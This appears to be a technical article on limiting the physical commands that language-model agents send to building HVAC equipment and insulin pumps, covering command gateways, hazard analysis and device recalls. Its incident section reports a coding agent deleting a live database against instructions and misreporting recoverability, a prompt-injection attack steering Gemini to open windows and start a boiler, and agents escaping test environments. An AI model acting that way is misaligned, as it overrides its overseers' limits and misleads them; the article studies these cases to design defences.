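# Bounding the physical actions of language-model agents in building and clinical control

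## How an agent's text becomes a physical action

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly reads observations, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, without a person typing each request. Most agents work with text and data, for example by editing code, searching records or filling in forms. A smaller number now control equipment. Engineers have connected language models to heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) systems in buildings and, in simulation, to insulin pumps. In these settings, the agent's output ultimately controls an actuator, a device such as a valve, damper, fan or pump motor that changes the physical world on command.

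Some of an agent's physical actions are irreversible. An insulin pump, for example, cannot draw back insulin it has delivered under the skin. People who build such systems therefore look for limits that hold whatever text the model produces. These limits apply at particular points between the model and the machine, so it helps to trace one command all the way through before discussing the limits.

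### From a temperature sensor to a valve

In an invented example, an office building's air handler, which cools air and blows it through the ducts, is supplying air at 16.2 °C on a warm afternoon, and the rooms are slowly getting too warm. Sensors report the supply-air and room temperatures to the building automation system, usually over BACnet, a communication protocol common in commercial buildings.

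A program copies the readings into a prompt, adds standing instructions and perhaps a page of the equipment manual, and sends it to the language model. The model returns text, which might be a paragraph of reasoning followed by a request to set the supply air to 13 °C. A parser then turns the text into a structured command that specifies the air handler, the property to change and the new value. Many systems make the model write in a fixed format so that the parser rarely fails, but this doesn't ensure that the value is sensible.

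The command then goes to the command gateway, the program between agent and equipment that accepts, alters or refuses each command. The gateway accepts 13 °C and writes it to the air handler's local controller as a new setpoint, the target value that the controller tries to hold. The local controller compares this with the measured 16.2 °C and opens the chilled-water valve. It partly closes the valve as the air cools, and it keeps making corrections long after the language model has finished writing. Local controllers are commonly proportional-integral controllers, which move the valve according to the present error plus the error that has built up over time.

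This cycle of measuring, acting and measuring again is a feedback loop, and the building has two. The local controller runs the inner loop, and the agent runs the outer one, checking the rooms from time to time and changing the target. Supervisory control means choosing setpoints and modes for faster local controllers instead of driving actuators directly.

Some experiments have skipped the inner loop for part of the equipment. The review *Exploring Gen-AI applications in building research and industry* (2024) describes a simulated office in which ChatGPT chose both the temperature of the water leaving the chiller (the machine that makes cold water) and the opening of the outdoor-air damper. The water temperature is a setpoint that the chiller's own controls try to reach, but the damper opening is a direct command to an actuator. If the model writes "100%" on a freezing morning, the damper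 opens fully unless something else in the building stops it.

The same experiment compared ChatGPT with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually favours the actions with higher rewards. The controller saved more energy than ChatGPT, but it went through 500 rounds of training and ChatGPT went through none. Reinforcement learning is common in this field, both as an alternative to language models and as a way to train them.

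### Seconds, minutes and hours

How much of the control work an agent can take over depends largely on its speed. A damper moves in seconds, while bringing another chiller into service takes minutes. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, cites a chiller-control system that needed about two seconds of model time for each decision. That is fast enough to decide which chillers should run but far too slow for the fastest HVAC loops, which repeat in less than a second. Designs that chain several model calls take longer still. The practical arrangement is therefore for the agent to supervise the conventional controllers that do the regulating.

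When a physical process is slow, a gateway or a person has time to check a command before it has much effect. The delay also makes mistakes harder to notice. An agent that sees no effect after ten minutes may repeat a command that was already working, and the effects then arrive together. In a building this usually makes a room uncomfortable, but with insulin it can cause a medical emergency.

### From a glucose sensor to an insulin pump

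People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which does damage over years, while too much causes dangerously low glucose (hypoglycaemia) within hours or less. An insulin pump delivers a continuous background flow, called the basal rate, and larger single doses, called boluses, to cover meals and correct high glucose.

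Three terms recur in work on these pumps. Continuous glucose monitoring uses a sensor under the skin that gives a reading every few minutes, which lags somewhat behind blood glucose. Insulin on board is an estimate of the delivered insulin that has not yet acted. Time in range is the share of time glucose is within a target band, typically 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a chain of functions that ends at an insulin pump. The input is the last hour of glucose readings, taken every five minutes, with the insulin delivered and any meals announced in that hour. A fixed program turns this into a structured prompt that gives, for example, a glucose level of 195 mg/dL, rising rapidly, with 2.5 units of insulin on board. A fairly small language model, which Sarkar trained to imitate a reinforcement-learning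 controller, writes a dose and a reason for it. The model has no direct write access to the pump. A decoder extracts the dose from the model's text, a deterministic safety layer compares it with limits specific to the patient, and only that layer's output reaches the pump.

Suppose the model asks for 3 units and this patient's ceiling for insulin on board is 4. With 2.5 units still active, the safety layer cuts the dose to 1.5. (The request and the ceiling are invented; the rule is Sarkar's.)

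This path resembles the one to the valve, except that it lacks the inner loop. The pump's motor can measure out 1.5 units precisely, but a plain pump has nothing that holds glucose at a target the way an air handler's controller holds a temperature. If the dose was wrong, it can't be corrected until the agent's next decision, and the remedies, stopping further delivery or having the person eat sugar, are weak.

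*DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of restoring an inner loop. In its simulator, the glucose sensor reports every five minutes, while the agent normally decides once an hour, plus a few extra times when an alarm or another event occurs. An ordinary closed-loop controller can run in the background and adjust the basal rate between the agent's decisions. One motive is to reduce the model's input text, since calling it every 15 minutes used about four times as much as calling it every hour. But the arrangement also returns the agent to a supervisory role.

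The simulator distinguishes the dose the agent requests from the dose the patient receives. The device interface checks every command against the pump's dose steps, maximum dose, minimum interval between boluses and current state, and records the reason for each rejection. The patient may not receive the full dose even when the interface accepts the command. In one simulated episode, a leak at the infusion site cut effective delivery to 15% of what the pump was sending, and the agent at first blamed unreported food or changing insulin needs. A gateway can limit what the pump sends, but it doesn't control how much the body absorbs.

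### Notation: what it means to bound an agent

Both paths fit one short description. The system is in some state *s*: temperatures, valve positions, glucose, insulin on board. The agent proposes an action *a*. Everything between the agent and the equipment, including the parser and the gateway, acts together as a function *F*, and the equipment receives

*u = F(a, s)*.

For each state there is a permitted set *A(s)*, the commands that the designers are willing to have carried out in that state. Bounding the agent means that

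*F(a, s)* lies in *A(s)* for every possible *a*, in every state *s*.

| Symbol | In the building | At the insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | supply air at 16.2 °C, rooms warm | glucose 195 mg/dL and rising, 2.5 units on board |
| *a* | "set supply air to 13 °C" | "give 3 units" |
| *A(s)* | setpoints from 12 to 18 °C | doses from 0 to 1.5 units |
| *u* | 13 °C | 1.5 units |

The set of permitted actions depends on the state, so a dose of 1.5 units may be permitted now but forbidden twenty minutes later. Li and colleagues similarly represent the agent's choices as a set that depends on the device and the history.

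"Every possible *a*" covers everything the model could write, including an empty reply, a number in the wrong unit, or an argument for a fatal dose. So *F* needs a default action, such as keeping the present setpoint, for text it cannot use, and that action must also lie in *A(s)*.

Altering a command and refusing it can have different results. The simplest alteration is clipping, in which the gateway replaces any value outside the limits with the nearest limit. Suppose the model outputs a setpoint of 55 in Fahrenheit, about 13 °C, but the gateway reads it as Celsius and clips it to the upper limit of 18 °C. The setpoint is now within bounds, but the building gets warm air when it needs cold. Refusing the command and keeping the old setpoint would have been better.

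The definition is a weaker guarantee than it may seem, because the agent can still choose any action inside *A(s)*. A dose with no basis in the readings still reaches the pump if it is small enough and no other check catches it. Sarkar's claim that the safety architecture makes the pump "impervious to isolated LLM hallucinations" is therefore too strong if it means that no invented dose gets through. The gateway also has to work from measurements, which can be wrong. In one DiabAgent episode, the glucose sensor read about 94 mg/dL while a finger-prick meter read 50. A permitted set calculated from 94 could allow insulin that nobody should give at 50.

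### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a bound

The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction in the prompt, such as "never set the supply air below 12 °C." This usually helps, but the prompt is part of the model's input and can only make some outputs more likely and others less likely. A bound must hold for every output, including unlikely ones. Neubauer and colleagues likewise find that, in building control, prompt engineering alone cannot enforce comfort, setpoint and equipment-capacity constraints.

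In DiabAgent, the prompt gave the agent the device's limits. In the episode with the leaking infusion site, the agent requested 60 boluses over three days. The interface rejected one of the 60 because it came too soon after the previous dose, which kept it from reaching the simulated patient.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans'* that Suresh Venkatarayalu, chief technology officer of Honeywell, a large maker of building controls, said customers demand 99.9999% accuracy and frontier models "could be at 85%". He was speaking at a conference, and the figures are not tied to a stated task. If they are taken, for illustration, as the share of correct commands from an agent that issues one every five minutes (105,120 a year), the agent would get nearly 16,000 commands wrong each year at 85% and about one every ten years at 99.9999%. Neither figure measures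 how much harm a wrong command would do.

An instruction also shares the prompt with other text, such as equipment names, maintenance notes and a patient's messages. Some of this text may contradict the instruction, accidentally or deliberately. A numerical check in the gateway does not use this text as input. A command can be unsafe even when the model explains it well, so Sarkar's design does not count the model's stated reasons as evidence of safety.

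Stating the limits in the prompt is still useful, because an agent given them should propose fewer commands that the gateway must alter or refuse. But the designer cannot rely on the prompt to enforce them.

### What is on the market in late 2026

Automatic adjustment of building settings is older than language-model agents. Honeywell (2020) promoted Forge Energy Optimization, which combined self-learning algorithms with "autonomous control". ES Magazine's *Honeywell Launches First Autonomous Building Sustainability Solution* described it as a closed-loop system that analyzes a building's energy use and changes its settings without operator input.

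Honeywell launched Forge Cognition on 14 October 2026 with technology from Nvidia and Dell. The platform runs AI agents and a simulated copy of the building on top of the existing control systems. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) reports that customers can operate it in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode and override it at any time. Pilots are under way at Nvidia's Voyager building in California, a hotel in Dubai, a shopping mall in Singapore, Vanderbilt University and two of Honeywell's own campuses.

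According to the launch announcement, the agents can "autonomously coordinate actions across existing systems". Venkatarayalu was more careful in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*. "We have not opened up an autonomy right now," he said. He expected people to stay in the loop for probably two to three years, after which customers would decide. He also said he would not deploy the agents without his control system in place. Honeywell sells that system, so the remark is partly a sales pitch, but it is also sound engineering. The company's chief executive, Vimal Kapur, had said in April that it would probably build systems "more augmented and less autonomous", as Lichtenberg (2026) recalled in November in *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*.

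The published results come from Honeywell and provide little evidence about control. At Voyager, which has about 900 pieces of equipment, the company reports up to 90% fewer unnecessary alerts from the building management system. This result measures alarm sorting, which an agent can do well without ever moving a valve. Honeywell and Nvidia have also identified energy savings of close to 10% but have not yet achieved them. Honeywell advertises more than 324,000 connected sites, but "connected" means that a site sends data to the platform, not that an agent runs it.

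There is also little independent evidence. Neubauer and colleagues searched only peer-reviewed work, through the end of March 2026, and found four studies that had reached a pilot in a real building and none that reported sustained operation. The two insulin controllers described above have so far treated only simulated patients.

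## Listing the harms the limits must prevent

Working back from the harms is a safer way to choose the set of permitted commands, *A(s)*, than copying the minimum and maximum from the equipment's data sheet. Copying is easier, but the data sheet's limits mostly protect the equipment. A fan running at an ordinary speed can still let contaminated air into a hospital corridor.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is an engineering method for identifying the harms that limits must prevent. John Thomas's chapter in the *STPA Handbook* divides it into four steps. Analysts name the losses and hazards, draw the system as a set of control loops, ask how each command could be unsafe, and then look for reasons why a controller might issue an unsafe command or why a safe one might not take effect.

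### From a loss to a limit

A loss is anything the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death, an injury or a ruined chiller. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss when conditions outside the system are at their worst. The two are separate because designers control only part of what happens. In the handbook's example, the operators of a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material but cannot control the wind. Similarly, the designer of an insulin controller cannot make the patient eat, so the hazard is "more insulin is active than the patient can safely absorb" rather than "the patient skips a meal".

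Inverting a hazard gives a constraint. The hazard "air flows from the isolation room into the corridor" becomes the constraint "air must flow from the corridor into the isolation room". A second constraint covers failure of the first. If the flow reverses, staff must find out and something must restore the correct direction.

The analysis then turns to individual commands. A command can cause a hazard because

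- it is missing,
- the controller gives it when it should not, or in the wrong amount or direction,
- it comes too early, too late or out of order, or
- it stops too soon or lasts too long.

According to the *STPA Handbook*, these categories provably cover every way a command can go wrong. An analyst may still overlook a situation in which a command goes wrong, or leave a command off the list.

Each entry has to state its context, because engineers would never build in a command that was always unsafe. The permitted set *A(s)* therefore depends on the state *s*. If the commands in a set *U* are unsafe whenever the state lies in a set *C*, then *A(s)* excludes *U* for every *s* in *C*. The same rule covers a missing command if it is treated as the command "change nothing". Where changing nothing is unsafe, *A(s)* excludes it, and the gateway must send a different command, which a gateway that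 can only refuse commands cannot do.

STPA is a worst-case method. An unsafe command stays on the list even if a safeguard would probably stop it, because the safeguard may fail. The method does not estimate how often anything happens.

### An isolation room's exhaust fan

Hospitals put patients with airborne infections such as tuberculosis in isolation rooms. Each room's exhaust fan removes more air than the supply brings in, which keeps the room's pressure below the corridor's, so air leaks inward. In the illustration below, an agent may change the fan's speed to save energy. The loss is somebody outside the room becoming infected, and the hazard is air flowing outward while the room's air may be infectious.

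| Fault in the command | How the hazard arises | Limit that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The supply airflow rises and the agent does not raise the exhaust | A local controller makes the exhaust follow the supply without waiting for the agent |
| Given wrongly | The agent slows the fan while an infectious patient is in the room | In isolation mode, no speed below the one that keeps air flowing inward |
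| Mistimed | After a power cut, the agent starts the supply fan before the exhaust fan | The supply fan cannot start until the exhaust is running |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | The agent ends full exhaust before the air has cleared, or keeps the empty-room speed after the next patient arrives | A fixed clearing time; the lower speed expires by itself and ends at once when staff select isolation |

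Only the "given wrongly" row calls for a plain numerical limit. The others need a timer, a rule about order, or a controller that acts when the agent doesn't. The direction of an error also matters. Hospitals keep rooms for patients with weak immune systems at higher pressure than the corridor to keep germs out. An agent that mixed up the two kinds of room could issue a reasonable-looking speed that has the opposite of the intended effect.

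Every limit in the table also depends on knowing whether the room is in isolation mode. If the building automation system reads this from a switch that nurses sometimes forget to set, all the limits fail at once. One fan can save so little energy that a designer might reasonably give the agent no control over it.

### An insulin bolus

Here the losses are death and injury from low or high glucose. The hazards are too much active insulin and too little insulin for too long. The second can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. If no insulin arrives, harm comes far sooner than the damage that moderately high glucose does over years.

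| Fault in the command | How the hazard arises | Limit that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The patient announces a meal and the agent gives nothing | After a set wait, an ordinary controller takes over or an alarm calls the patient |
| Given wrongly | The agent doses while glucose is falling, or requests ten times the right amount | A maximum dose, a ceiling on insulin on board, and no correction dose at low or falling glucose |
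| Mistimed | The agent sees no confirmation and sends the same dose again, or sends a meal dose hours late | A minimum interval, a unique number for each dose so that a repeat has no effect, and an expiry time on requests |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | A bolus spread over several hours continues after the patient vomits the meal | The pump cancels the remainder when glucose falls below a threshold |

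An ordinary bolus is a single command with no meaningful duration, so the last row applies only to a bolus that the pump spreads over time.

Preventing the harm in one row can also cause the harm in another. Every refusal under "given wrongly" creates a missing dose, and if the ceiling on insulin on board is too low, the gateway will keep refusing insulin that the patient needs. A designer who counts only overdoses will set limits that are too tight. The building has less of this conflict because full exhaust is nearly always the safe choice for an isolation room, while an insulin pump has no comparable setting.

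### A four-day infusion in four hours

Documented accidents help check whether such tables are complete. One of the most thoroughly investigated did not involve AI. On 31 July 2006, a 43-year-old woman left a Canadian cancer clinic with a portable pump containing 5,250 mg of fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug. The infusion should have lasted four days, but it ran out in four hours. She died on 22 August. *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007), by ISMP Canada, a non-profit institute for medication safety, reconstructs the error.

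To convert a dose in milligrams over four days into a rate in millilitres per hour, the nurse had to divide by four days, by 24 hours and by the concentration. The nurse left out the 24 and got 28.8 mL per hour instead of 1.2. The pharmacy label prominently displayed the 24-hour volume, 28.8 mL, with the hourly rate after it in parentheses, so the wrong rate seemed to match. A second nurse, on the way to another task and without a calculator, did the calculation mentally and on paper and agreed. The pump accepted the rate and did not display how long the infusion would take.

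In the terms of STPA, this was a command given in the wrong amount. A single maximum for the whole pump would not have stopped it, because 28.8 mL per hour was normal for other infusions at the clinic. A hard limit for this drug and treatment would have. So would a check on duration: the bag's volume divided by the programmed rate gave about four hours, and the order said four days. ISMP Canada recommended portable pumps that block excessive rates, and compared them to cars that will not go into gear unless the driver's foot is on the brake. (Many hospital pumps now take such limits from a stored drug library.)

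Having one language model review another's doses could fail as the nurses' double check did. ISMP Canada found that the second nurse's check was not truly independent. Two models that read the same misleading label could make the same mistake, whereas the duration check uses a separate fact from the order.

The institute found seven similar cases, all fatal, and another patient who survived a similar overdose, having by chance not received the full dose of a second toxic drug. These numbers don't give a death rate, because fatal overdoses are more likely to be published or reported than those patients survive. There is also no count of the four-day infusions that ran correctly. Information about the earlier cases was hard to find or unavailable, and staff at the clinic had little reason to suspect the danger. Fifteen years later, the institute was still receiving reports of severe harm and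 death with portable pumps, and these reports prompted ISMP Canada's *Ambulatory Infusion Pumps* (2021).

### Pump failures and recalls

A broader record comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Its *White Paper* (2010) documents about 56,000 reports of adverse events with infusion pumps and 87 pump recalls from 2005 through 2009. Fourteen of the recalls were Class I, the category for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. The most common problems were software defects, confusing screens, and mechanical or electrical failures.

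Two of the FDA's examples call for different limits. In one, a pump occasionally registered a single press of the zero key as two zeros, which can turn 10 into 100. A maximum dose will often stop an error of that size, provided the pump checks the number it is about to use. In the other, the screen did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. Using the wrong unit changes a weight-based dose by a factor of 2.2, and the result may well stay under a maximum set high enough for large patients. The better limit is to require a unit and compare the entered weight with the one on record.

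The FDA also cites an estimate of more than two million pumps in US healthcare settings in 2006. That works out to roughly one report a year for every 180 pumps, but this is not an accident rate, because a report can describe a malfunction that hurt nobody, many harms go unreported, and the number of infusions is unknown.

Conventional software has made mistakes that an agent could make too. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) concerns Tandem Diabetes Care pumps that misjudged the glucose trend across a gap in sensor data if the reading at either end of the gap was above 255 mg/dL. The pumps could then deliver too much or too little insulin. A limit to prevent this harm would block automatic corrections based on a trend until enough fresh readings have arrived. Slides by Thomas (2024) describe the same kind of error in a spacecraft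 whose software, working as designed, wrongly registered a landing and disabled the thrusters while the craft was still in the air.

That Tandem recall covered 63 units. A later one covered 122,958 Tandem pumps that might give an unexpected automatic correction bolus, according to FDA data reproduced by RegDataLab (2025). The later recall was only Class II, but neither the class nor the number of pumps shows how many people were hurt. A ceiling on insulin on board would cap the overdose from such a fault, though it would not prevent every wrong bolus.

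A device can also have a limit and fail to apply it. RecallCheck's *ICU Medical Plum Duo* (2025), a copy of another FDA notice, describes a hospital pump in which one sequence of steps could bypass the maximum-dose alert. The manufacturer found this in its own testing. The remedy is to check the dose at the last point before the motor, which every route through the software must pass.

#### When insulin stops

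Several recalls belong in the "missing" row. In March 2026 Beta Bionics corrected software in 1,080 of its iLet pumps. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026) explains that after a delayed sensor reading, a pump could switch to a fallback mode. This mode still delivered background insulin and meal doses the patient requested, but it no longer reduced or suspended insulin for low glucose, a protection the patient relied on. A loud alarm with a prompt for a finger-prick reading, repeated until the patient responded, would have limited the harm.

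Stopping a device can also be dangerous. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025) puts a recall of Tandem's Mobi pumps in the most serious class, and AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0427-2026* attributes it to a false motor fault that halts insulin delivery. Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA Class I recall* reports that software faults in Ivenix hospital pumps could delay or interrupt infusions, with two serious injuries by November 2025. Limits on commands can't fix these faults, so patients need an alarm that works independently of the faulty software and another way to get the drug.

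A Tandem phone app kept crashing and restarting, and the extra Bluetooth traffic drained the insulin pump's battery until the pump shut down. The FDA classified the recall as Class I (*Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, 2024), and at least 224 people reported complications, according to Popular Science's *FDA issues recall for diabetes app after over 200 reported injuries*. An analyst who listed only faulty doses would have missed this hazard, because it involved no faulty dose command. An agent that polls a pump or a building controller too often could also shut it down, so even requests to read data need a rate limit.

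#### When the pump delivers something else

Some failures happen after the last point where software can intervene. Insulet recalled Omnipod insulin pumps because a tear in the tubing could leak insulin onto the skin, sometimes without an alert. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* lists 24 serious injuries and no deaths as of May 2026. *Medtronic MiniMed Paradigm Pump Insulin Recall* (Recalled This Week, 2026) reports that raising one of Medtronic's MiniMed pumps above the infusion site can deliver extra insulin, and lowering it can deliver less.

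According to Newsroom America's *FDA Updates BD Alaris Infusion Set Recall, Warns of Worse Pump Performance* (2026), BD found that some tubing sets for its Alaris hospital pumps performed worse than it had previously disclosed, most commonly at rates under 1 mL per hour. BD had reported no serious injuries or deaths by August 2026.

A ceiling on the commanded dose would not have stopped any of these failures. Designers can allow for inaccurate delivery by setting the limit some margin below the dose that would do harm. The only protection against a leak is to measure the patient rather than assume that the insulin the pump sent has arrived.

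### What agents have done so far

The best-known agent failures have damaged data. In July 2025 a coding agent run by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. The agent had been told repeatedly not to make changes, according to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page. It told the user, Jason Lemkin, that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself.

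The freeze existed only as an instruction. An account without permission to write to the live database would have stopped the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, afterwards announced much the same limit, automatic separation of development and live databases, "to prevent this categorically" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). The building equivalent is to withdraw the agent's write access to a room's fan while the room is in isolation. Because the agent also made a false statement about recovery, a designer should decide in advance which actions are reversible and never ask the agent.

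Less than a year later, another coding agent wiped the live database of the company PocketOS, causing an outage of more than 30 hours. *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, attributes the incident to excessive access and fragile backups. Narrower permissions would have prevented this deletion too. These two well-publicised cases show that the failure can recur at different companies, but they don't show how many agents work for months without such a deletion.

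#### Agents and physical equipment

An attack on Google's assistant came closer to causing physical harm. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) showed that hostile content could make Gemini open the windows and switch on the boiler in an apartment. Android Authority (2025) reports that Google says it has fixed the specific flaws. Defences against hostile text would help, but it is more dependable to give the assistant no control over such devices, or to require a person to confirm the action at the device.

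Google had already barred Gemini from some actions on devices such as locks, doors, gates and garage doors, according to documentation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The examples did not include windows or boilers. Google also told users not to depend on the assistant where a device that failed to switch on or off could hurt someone, in effect a warning about missing commands and commands held too long.

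The researchers rated 73% of the threats they chose to analyse as high or critical in severity. Neither that figure nor a demonstration in one apartment can measure how often anyone attacks a home this way.

OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) describes a 2026 case in which work by security researchers at Forescout accidentally destroyed hardware. They were using the language model Claude to help adapt an attack from one industrial controller to another, and the model still needed significant human guidance. The entry is a short machine-written summary of a laboratory attack test, so it is weak evidence about agents that run buildings. Testing the code first on a sufficiently accurate simulated controller would have prevented the damage.

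The other prominent incidents of mid-2026 took place in software. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes models from several companies that got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems, often through unintended openings. One intrusion went undetected for months. An agent with a second route to the equipment can bypass every check in the gateway, so valves and pumps should accept commands only from the gateway and authorised people.

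Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, worries about agents that try to repair a fault, make it worse, and keep trying while people struggle to take back control. This is a forecast, but it suggests two limits that are easy to add now, a cap on repeated corrective actions and a manual mode that the agent cannot switch off.

### How often agents cause physical harm

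As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a language-model agent injuring a person through an actuator. This is weak evidence that the agents are safe, because so few of them control anything that could injure someone. Honeywell's building agents are in pilots, as Climate Control News reported in October, and the insulin agents have treated only simulated patients.

A short record without injuries proves little about safety. If injuries occur independently at a constant rate and none has occurred in *T* agent-years of operation, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*T* per agent per year. Ten agents running for a year without an injury would therefore still be compatible with 0.3 injuries per agent per year, or about one every three years, which no hospital would accept. Lowering the limit to one injury per agent in a thousand years would take 3,000 agent-years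 without an injury, and nobody publishes how many agent-years have accumulated so far.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products for securing agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But even a neutral list, however long, would give only a count of incidents, not the rate at which they occur.

The reporting rules leave gaps as well. RecallCheck explains that US healthcare facilities must report deaths and serious injuries related to medical devices, while patients may report them voluntarily. So a bad insulin dose at home may never enter the record. People also report only what they recognise, and the FDA warns that users of the Alaris tubing may not realise that poor pump performance caused a change in a patient's condition. Building automation appears to have no comparable public register.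 If an agent let an isolation room's airflow reverse for an hour, an infection might appear weeks later with nothing to connect it to the reversal.

Operators could collect better evidence themselves. The gateway handles every command, so it can record how many the agent sent, how many the gateway altered or refused, and under which rule. Those records would give the total number of commands, which accident reports lack, and would reveal near misses before anyone was hurt. They would not show whether a command that the rules allowed caused harm, so operators would also have to compare them with what happened to the room or the patient.

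## Restricting the commands the agent can send

An agent that has no command for an isolation room's exhaust fan cannot slow the fan, whatever it writes. Each command the designer allows needs its own limits, so the designer should first decide how many commands the agent gets.

### Raw writes, typed commands and a choice of controllers

The widest interface is raw writes, which let the agent send any value to any control point. BACnet permits this by default. Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* explains that any device or program can write to another's writable properties. A large building has thousands of points, and with raw writes the permitted set *A(s)* has to cover all of them. But the agent can also do useful things nobody planned for, such as moving a suspect valve through its full travel and watching how the temperature responds.

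Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, draw on agents that operate X-ray instruments at Argonne National Laboratory. They reserve device-level access for diagnosis and setup, and recommend high-level commands for ordinary work, such as one that acquires an image at a given location. The agent supplies the location, and tested code moves the motors, opens the shutter and reads the detector in the right order.

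A narrower interface offers typed commands on a short list of points. A typed command has fixed fields, each of which accepts one kind of value in one unit. In the simulated five-zone office used in *ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the agent can send ten numbers every 15 minutes: a heating and a cooling setpoint for each zone. The heating range ends at 23.25 °C, where the cooling range begins, so no permitted heating setpoint can exceed a cooling setpoint. Designers can also restrict each agent separately. *OptAgent* (2026) describes 11 specialised building agents, each with an explicit list of the software tools it may call.

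The drawback of a short list is that the agent can't use equipment the list leaves out. If it correctly works out that a damper is stuck but has no damper command, it can only tell somebody. Sometimes the manufacturer, rather than the designer, determines which commands are available. In the home trial reported in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), the controllers could change only setpoints, because the researchers had no access to the heat pump's internal control logic. Controllers in simulations often set the heat output directly, so their results may not carry over to a real home.

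The most restrictive interface lets the agent choose only among controllers that engineers have already vetted. The agent outputs a controller's name, and that controller sets the temperatures and valve positions. For an insulin pump, the agent would choose between the normal and exercise modes of a conventional closed-loop controller. This interface is the least flexible, since the agent can only produce behaviour that one of the controllers already has.

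### The Karlsruhe heat-pump study

Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, tested a choice of controllers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They trained four controllers by reinforcement learning to run a heat pump in a simulated house. Every five minutes each controller proposed an action between −1 (full cooling) and 1 (full heating), together with an estimate of its immediate reward. The reward combined comfort with electricity cost. A language model read the proposals, the room temperature and short forecasts of price and setpoint, and then did one of two things. In guided mode it named one controller. In weighted mode it gave weights *w₁* and *w₂* to two controllers, and the heat pump received

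*u = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂*, with both weights at least 0 and *w₁ + w₂* = 1.

The table gives the mean reward per day over ten simulated days. PPO, the best of the four controllers, scored 221.4 on its own.

| Language model | Guided | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 232.7 | 228.9 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 231.3 | 224.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 208.4 | 216.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 204.5 | 206.4 |

GPT-4.1 in guided mode beat PPO by 5.1%. On matched days the average gain was 11.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.4 to 18.4, so it was probably not due to chance. The two small models did worse than PPO in both modes, which contradicts the paper's remark that both modes consistently outperform the standalone controllers. The study also doesn't establish that the task needed a language model, because it did not compare the models with a one-line program that always picks the proposal with the highest estimated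 reward.

The design is only as safe as its worst controller, because a confused or manipulated model may pick that one every time. Here the worst controller averaged 182.7 and varied about three times as much from day to day as PPO, so training alone had not ensured that it was fit to use. Switching adds another risk, since two controllers that each hold a room steady can make it swing if the agent keeps alternating between them. Preventing this requires a rule that covers a sequence of commands, such as a minimum time between switches.

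The gateway has to check a blend of two proposed commands as well as the proposals themselves. A weighted average of two numbers always lies between them, so it stays within any permitted range that contains both, but it can fall into a gap if the permitted set has one. For example, a compressor may be permitted to be off or to run at 30% to 100% of full speed. An equal blend of "off" and "40%" is 20%, a speed at which the compressor cannot safely run.

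### The gateway's checks, in order

With either typed commands or a choice of controllers, the command gateway still has to decide on each request. For the request to set the supply air to 13 °C, it would work through these checks:

1. It confirms who sent the command, using a credential that the agent's program holds and the model never sees. A name written in the model's text proves nothing.
2. It looks for the point on the list for that sender and refuses anything that is missing from the list.
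3. It checks the type and unit. "Thirteen-ish" fails, and so does 13 without a unit.
4. It compares the value with the permitted range for the present state. It reads that state from the sensors itself, because an agent that reports its own readings can in effect choose its own limits.
5. It checks the age of the readings that the agent used. A decision based on a temperature from 40 minutes ago may be a good answer to a situation that has passed.
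6. It checks the expiry time. If a network fault holds the request in a queue for an hour, the gateway should discard it.
7. It writes the value, reads the point back and logs the result. It logs refused commands as well, with the rule that stopped them.

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, built a gateway of this kind for a real air-handling plant in South Korea that dries air for industrial use. Every command goes through the same code, which checks that the point is on the permitted list and then that the value is within range. It then checks whether a person has recently written to the plant, so that the agent doesn't undo an operator's work. Finally, it limits the size of each step and the total change per hour, and enforces a wait between changes. The gateway then writes the value, reads it back and records it. The agents brought the controlled variable into its target band in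 12 of 14 live runs. This result doesn't measure how well the gateway stops bad commands, which would require sending it bad commands deliberately.

The plant also had a series of setpoint changes that came from outside the agent's server. A gateway cannot check or log changes that bypass it. Du and colleagues therefore prefer to put the restriction in the control system's own network, between the agent's computer and the equipment. There it applies to every program on that computer, and no change to the agent's code can remove it. They also recommend a lock that only one program can hold at a time. The lock has to expire if that program crashes, and an operator has to be able to revoke it.

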